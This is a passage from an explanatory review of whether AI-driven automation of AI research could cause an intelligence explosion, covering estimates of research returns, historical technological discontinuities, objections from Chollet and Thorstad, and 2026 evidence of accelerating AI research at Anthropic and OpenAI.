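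He also addressed the idea that only large experiments matter. Over the previous ten years, he argued, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world could run fewer experiments near the largest scale. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it had not. This is good evidence that large experiments were not the main constraint in the past, but weaker evidence that they would not constrain a company with millions of AI researchers. Past companies had far fewer researchers, so their progress may have been limited by a shortage of people rather than of experiments.

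Davidson gave the bottleneck some weight. He thought the elasticity was probably between about 0.83 and 1, which would let research speed up at least thirtyfold before reaching a ceiling. Forethought described the bottleneck as probably minor in the early stages but potentially major later. Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training computation would grow a hundred-thousandfold within a year without more hardware.

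### Two calibrations from 2026

The estimates so far concern a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration while people still do much of the work. They define this as AI progress that would keep speeding up even if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability.

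The model sets r, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If better algorithms help as much as more computing power does, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The product of r and the resulting percentage gain in research productivity can exceed 1 only if each extra point raises productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

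Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. In February 2025, AI coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's Claude models then gained 16 points, and Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which is about what sixteen successive gains of 9% would produce. Gains of 15% would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising as AI becomes useful for more of the work.

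The 15% threshold is uncertain. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every kind of software improvement, grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would be enough.

They also distinguish a lasting acceleration from a temporary spurt. AI may speed up only the parts of research where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. Code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold, and after that progress depends on the parts of research that AI has not accelerated.

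Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected that the standard equation implies some number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore split AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

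An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that people still do hold up the work. If only capability improves, the same total amount of AI labour must be spread over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return, and the lower of the two determines whether growth eventually accelerates.

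For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates into a growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, near the bottom of the range of 1 to 4 that he lists for Eth and Davidson. For capability, he used the length of tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The evaluation group METR found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, but it assumes that research at AI companies has a mix of short and long tasks similar to METR's.

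| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% is the share of 200,000 simulations in which both returns exceeded 1, with inputs drawn from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He says it is not a probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the lower return in 80% of simulations. His model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot be used to answer the objection that Whitfill and Wu tested.

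### Why the calibrations differ and what could settle them

The two calibrations give similar returns to research, 1 and 1.07, and differ mainly in how much AI contributes to research effort. At a 9% gain per point, a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.6% to research effort today, because people and experiments still supply much of the rest. Tadepalli's model describes the long run if recent trends continue. By then AI does nearly all the tasks, and where efficiency is the constraint, a 1% improvement adds a full 1%. The feedback could therefore be too weak for self-sustaining acceleration now but strong enough later.

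Tadepalli wants better measurements of how quickly the most advanced models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, and of how research effort affects that rate. Estimates of efficiency growth from his four sources range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his simulations, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

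Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for figures on the computing power used to train models since 2024, and for a breakdown of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. They also want randomised trials to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. The spending figures would help with the computing-power question too. The researchers cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a very different split from the one Whitfill and Wu assumed.

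The most direct test of the bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though AI systems could stand in for some of the human researchers. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected little from more researchers alone but a great deal from both together, that would suggest computing power is the bottleneck.

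## AI Impacts' review and the case against a fast takeoff

Estimates of r rest on limited data about AI research. Another way to judge how likely a fast takeoff is would be to look at how often technologies have advanced suddenly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Katja Grace launched the review for the research group AI Impacts in February 2018. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) complained that years of debate had changed few minds and hoped that a written list of the arguments would help.

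### How often technologies jump

A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of progress far above its past trend. AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one gained 250 at once, that would be a five-year discontinuity. The review's real chess example, a jump in ratings in 2007, was worth slightly more than five years. The size depends partly on a judgement about how the old trend would have continued.

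By 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities equivalent to more than ten years of progress, though it knew of several other likely ones. It excluded cases in which a quantity first rises above zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because every new product would then count as an infinitely large discontinuity.

AI Impacts worked on the historical study from at least 2015 to 2019, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. In a 2020 update, Grace reported that the group had examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. The group had chosen many of the trends because somebody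 suspected a jump, so large jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

A nuclear explosion requires a critical mass of uranium or plutonium, so explosives could not improve gradually from dynamite to atomic bombs. A discontinuity in AI would be more likely if AI were similarly almost useless below some threshold of ability. Language models have so far been useful at many different levels of ability.

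### The arguments for a jump in AI

AI Impacts reviewed the reasons to think AI might be exceptional and found none convincing, though it called the question open. Grace added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about it disagreed with her.

One argument for a fast takeoff is Yudkowsky's claim that a modest change in the brain made humans far more capable than chimpanzees. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so the gap in those abilities is a poor measure of how quickly a process aimed at them would advance. Selection for those abilities might have produced chimp-sized brains only somewhat worse than ours at human tasks. AI developers do aim at human tasks, and they have built many systems that are somewhat worse than people, which is consistent with this reply. AI Impacts also suspected, as Hanson did, that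 people owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge.

Another possibility is that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm whose discovery would cause a jump. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities remain rare. It also allowed that existing neural networks might be that algorithm and need only more hardware and adjustment, in which case progress could be gradual. The history of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, fits the gradual account. Patel (2026) points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that many researchers had recognised the value of attention, the transformer's central component, before the design was published in 2017.

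AI Impacts also thought it was a mistake to infer a jump from the ease of copying software, even though the first human-level AI could quickly become millions. Copying can magnify a jump but not create one. A new audio player, for example, can spread to every computer, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse and just as easy to copy.

AI Impacts responded to the intelligence explosion argument by saying that positive feedback loops are common and "very rarely move fast enough and far enough to become a dominant dynamic". *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* illustrates why with a factory example. A company spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in a process that is 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than sixteen years to recover the investment. The savings could pay for further improvements, but the loop is far too weak to grow.

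AI Impacts named two findings that would make the explosion argument strong:

- a good reason to expect this particular loop to be unusually fast and persistent
- quantitative models, based on current relationships between the relevant variables, that point to very fast growth in intelligence

The 2025 and 2026 models partly address both. Their estimates of the returns to software research are near or above the threshold, and far higher than those for the economy generally. Developers can also use better software almost at once. This is a reason to expect a fast loop, though not necessarily a persistent one. Forethought's simulations produce very fast growth, but they assume that AI has already taken over the research. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues uses current relationships, as AI Impacts asked, and its central estimate falls short of self-sustaining acceleration. AI Impacts'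 2018 reply is therefore weaker than it was, but still reasonable.

### A takeoff can be gradual and still fast

AI Impacts conceded that an intelligence explosion could happen without a discontinuity. Each step could be only a little faster than the last, yet growth could still accelerate so quickly that people would experience it as a jump. A low rate of discontinuities is therefore much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than against a sudden one.

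In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At a typical recent growth rate of 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Suppose later doublings take eight years, four years, two years and one year. This takeoff would count as slow, even though output grows eightfold in the last seven years. If the economy went straight from 3% growth to doubling in one year, the takeoff would be fast.

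Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone can build an AI that transforms the economy in a year, somebody will probably be able to build a weaker one that transforms it over several years, and will have good reason to use it. The weaker AI would make the early changes larger, so a slow takeoff in his sense could bring powerful AI sooner than a fast one.

His test measures the economy rather than AI itself, which is a weakness when the two change at different speeds. A company might improve its software a thousandfold in a few months while factories, hospitals and regulators changed little. World output would then barely reflect the takeoff until later.

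### Chollet on science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. His main example is science, in which knowledge produces better instruments, computers and methods, which produce more knowledge. The number of scientists has also doubled every 15 to 20 years. Yet Chollet judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not moving much faster than in 1920. He concluded that bottlenecks and diminishing returns limit such systems to linear progress or make them level off.

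Yudkowsky replied that world economic output refutes the general claim, since it has grown exponentially or faster over most timescales. As with Chalmers's premise, the answer also depends on the scale used to measure progress. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, which is linear growth if progress is counted in doublings.

There is a better reply to the example of science itself. Science improves scientists' tools but hardly changes how fast they think, and most of the additional scientists came from larger populations and budgets. If research were automated, both the number and the quality of researchers would depend on earlier progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI research workforce a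 hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

Mathematics, one of Chollet's examples, sped up once AI began doing the work. Patel reports that AI has produced hundreds of important results and solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He accepts that the gains are mostly where answers are easy to check. These results show that new kinds of researcher can speed up a field beyond its long-run pace, but they are not an example of recursive self-improvement, because a theorem doesn't usually improve the AI that proved it.

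Chollet's evidence is still relevant to how strongly returns diminish. If extra effort yielded as little in AI research as he thinks it did in physics, automating AI research would produce a burst of progress that soon faded. The estimates for software suggest much better returns, but none is precise enough to rule out that outcome.

### Thorstad on harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

The philosopher David Thorstad developed several of these objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues against the strong version of the claim, in which growth accelerates, and thinks it needs correspondingly strong evidence.

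He argues first that good ideas become harder to find. By the 2010s, keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. This alone does not rule out an explosion, which also depends on how much progress the extra effort produced. Research effort doubled about four times, while chip density doubled more than twenty times over the same four decades or so. That is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, well above the one-for-one rate at which a self-improvement loop could sustain itself. Chip progress did not explode, because chips were not doing the research and each new generation needed new factories.

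Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI did 90% of the research instantly but people still took as long to do the other 10%, research would be only ten times faster, however good the AI became. Chan and colleagues reply that automation may advance quickly enough to keep removing such bottlenecks, and they cite a model in which it does. They admit that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress. They also consider the evidence mixed on whether computing power for experiments would be a bottleneck.

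Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, though developers can keep improving it after the main training run. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that intelligence cannot become infinite in finite time unless the length of each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. He also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. A minimum training time would therefore rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but not very rapid growth.

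Thorstad's third objection is that machines need energy and hardware, and that components cannot shrink forever. These limits would end any explosion, but they may be too distant to prevent one. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the companies employ now. Physical limits are therefore a stronger objection to endless growth than to several years of progress in a single year, which would be enough to worry most people who take the explosion seriously.

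### The dispute over current evidence

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there is no sign of runaway acceleration. He says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

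The central figures in Cunningham and colleagues' model imply a shortfall of less than twofold, but they depend on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic employees reported. If the same advance in AI had made employees only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, the model would support Naam's range.

One day after Naam's essay, Chan and colleagues published their paper, warning that governments are unprepared. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Davidson and Eth, who produced some of the earlier estimates in this field, are also co-authors. The paper cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year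 and a half. Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that AI's effect on research is not yet strong enough to trigger an explosion but, unlike him, they say the newest systems are probably approaching that point.

#### Faster work

Most of the companies' own figures measure research work, which is easier to count than research progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate, which some of his colleagues dispute, assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. If he is right, Naam's estimate of the loop is too low, but a twofold gain would still leave the loop well short of sustaining itself in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

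Anthropic also measured the share of its AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. The direct effect on speed could still be modest. If these are shares of working time, and the other 74% takes as long as before, the work would be only about 1.35 times faster even if Claude finished its share instantly. The true effect is probably larger, since AI also helps with the rest.

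OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. This figure measures the volume of work, not its importance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

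In a November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models. Such gaps would be expected under Thorstad's bottleneck argument, although the overall success rate doubled in seven months.

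#### Faster overall progress

By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The finding is evidence against a steady pace of progress, but a new kind of model can speed up progress without AI having done the research.

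METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, looking directly for AI's contribution. They interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data and took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

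The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

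This is evidence of faster overall progress, at least on well-specified tasks at one company. It is stronger evidence than a count of code or completed tasks because it measures the models that the research produced. Naam may have missed the change because much of it was not public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

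Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), but Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

#### Self-sustaining acceleration

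The doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was still adding computers and researchers.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must have become for overall AI progress to double in speed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Better models come from more training compute and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

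Her calculation is rough, but if it is approximately right, AI is speeding up researchers far more than Naam's estimate suggests. It also implies that a tenfold gain in research labour produces only a twofold gain in progress. As further improvements become harder to find, AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to keep Anthropic at its new pace. Cotra thinks it may well grow fast enough to raise the pace further, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's data cover the first doubling of the pace, and whether a second follows will become clear over the next few generations of models.
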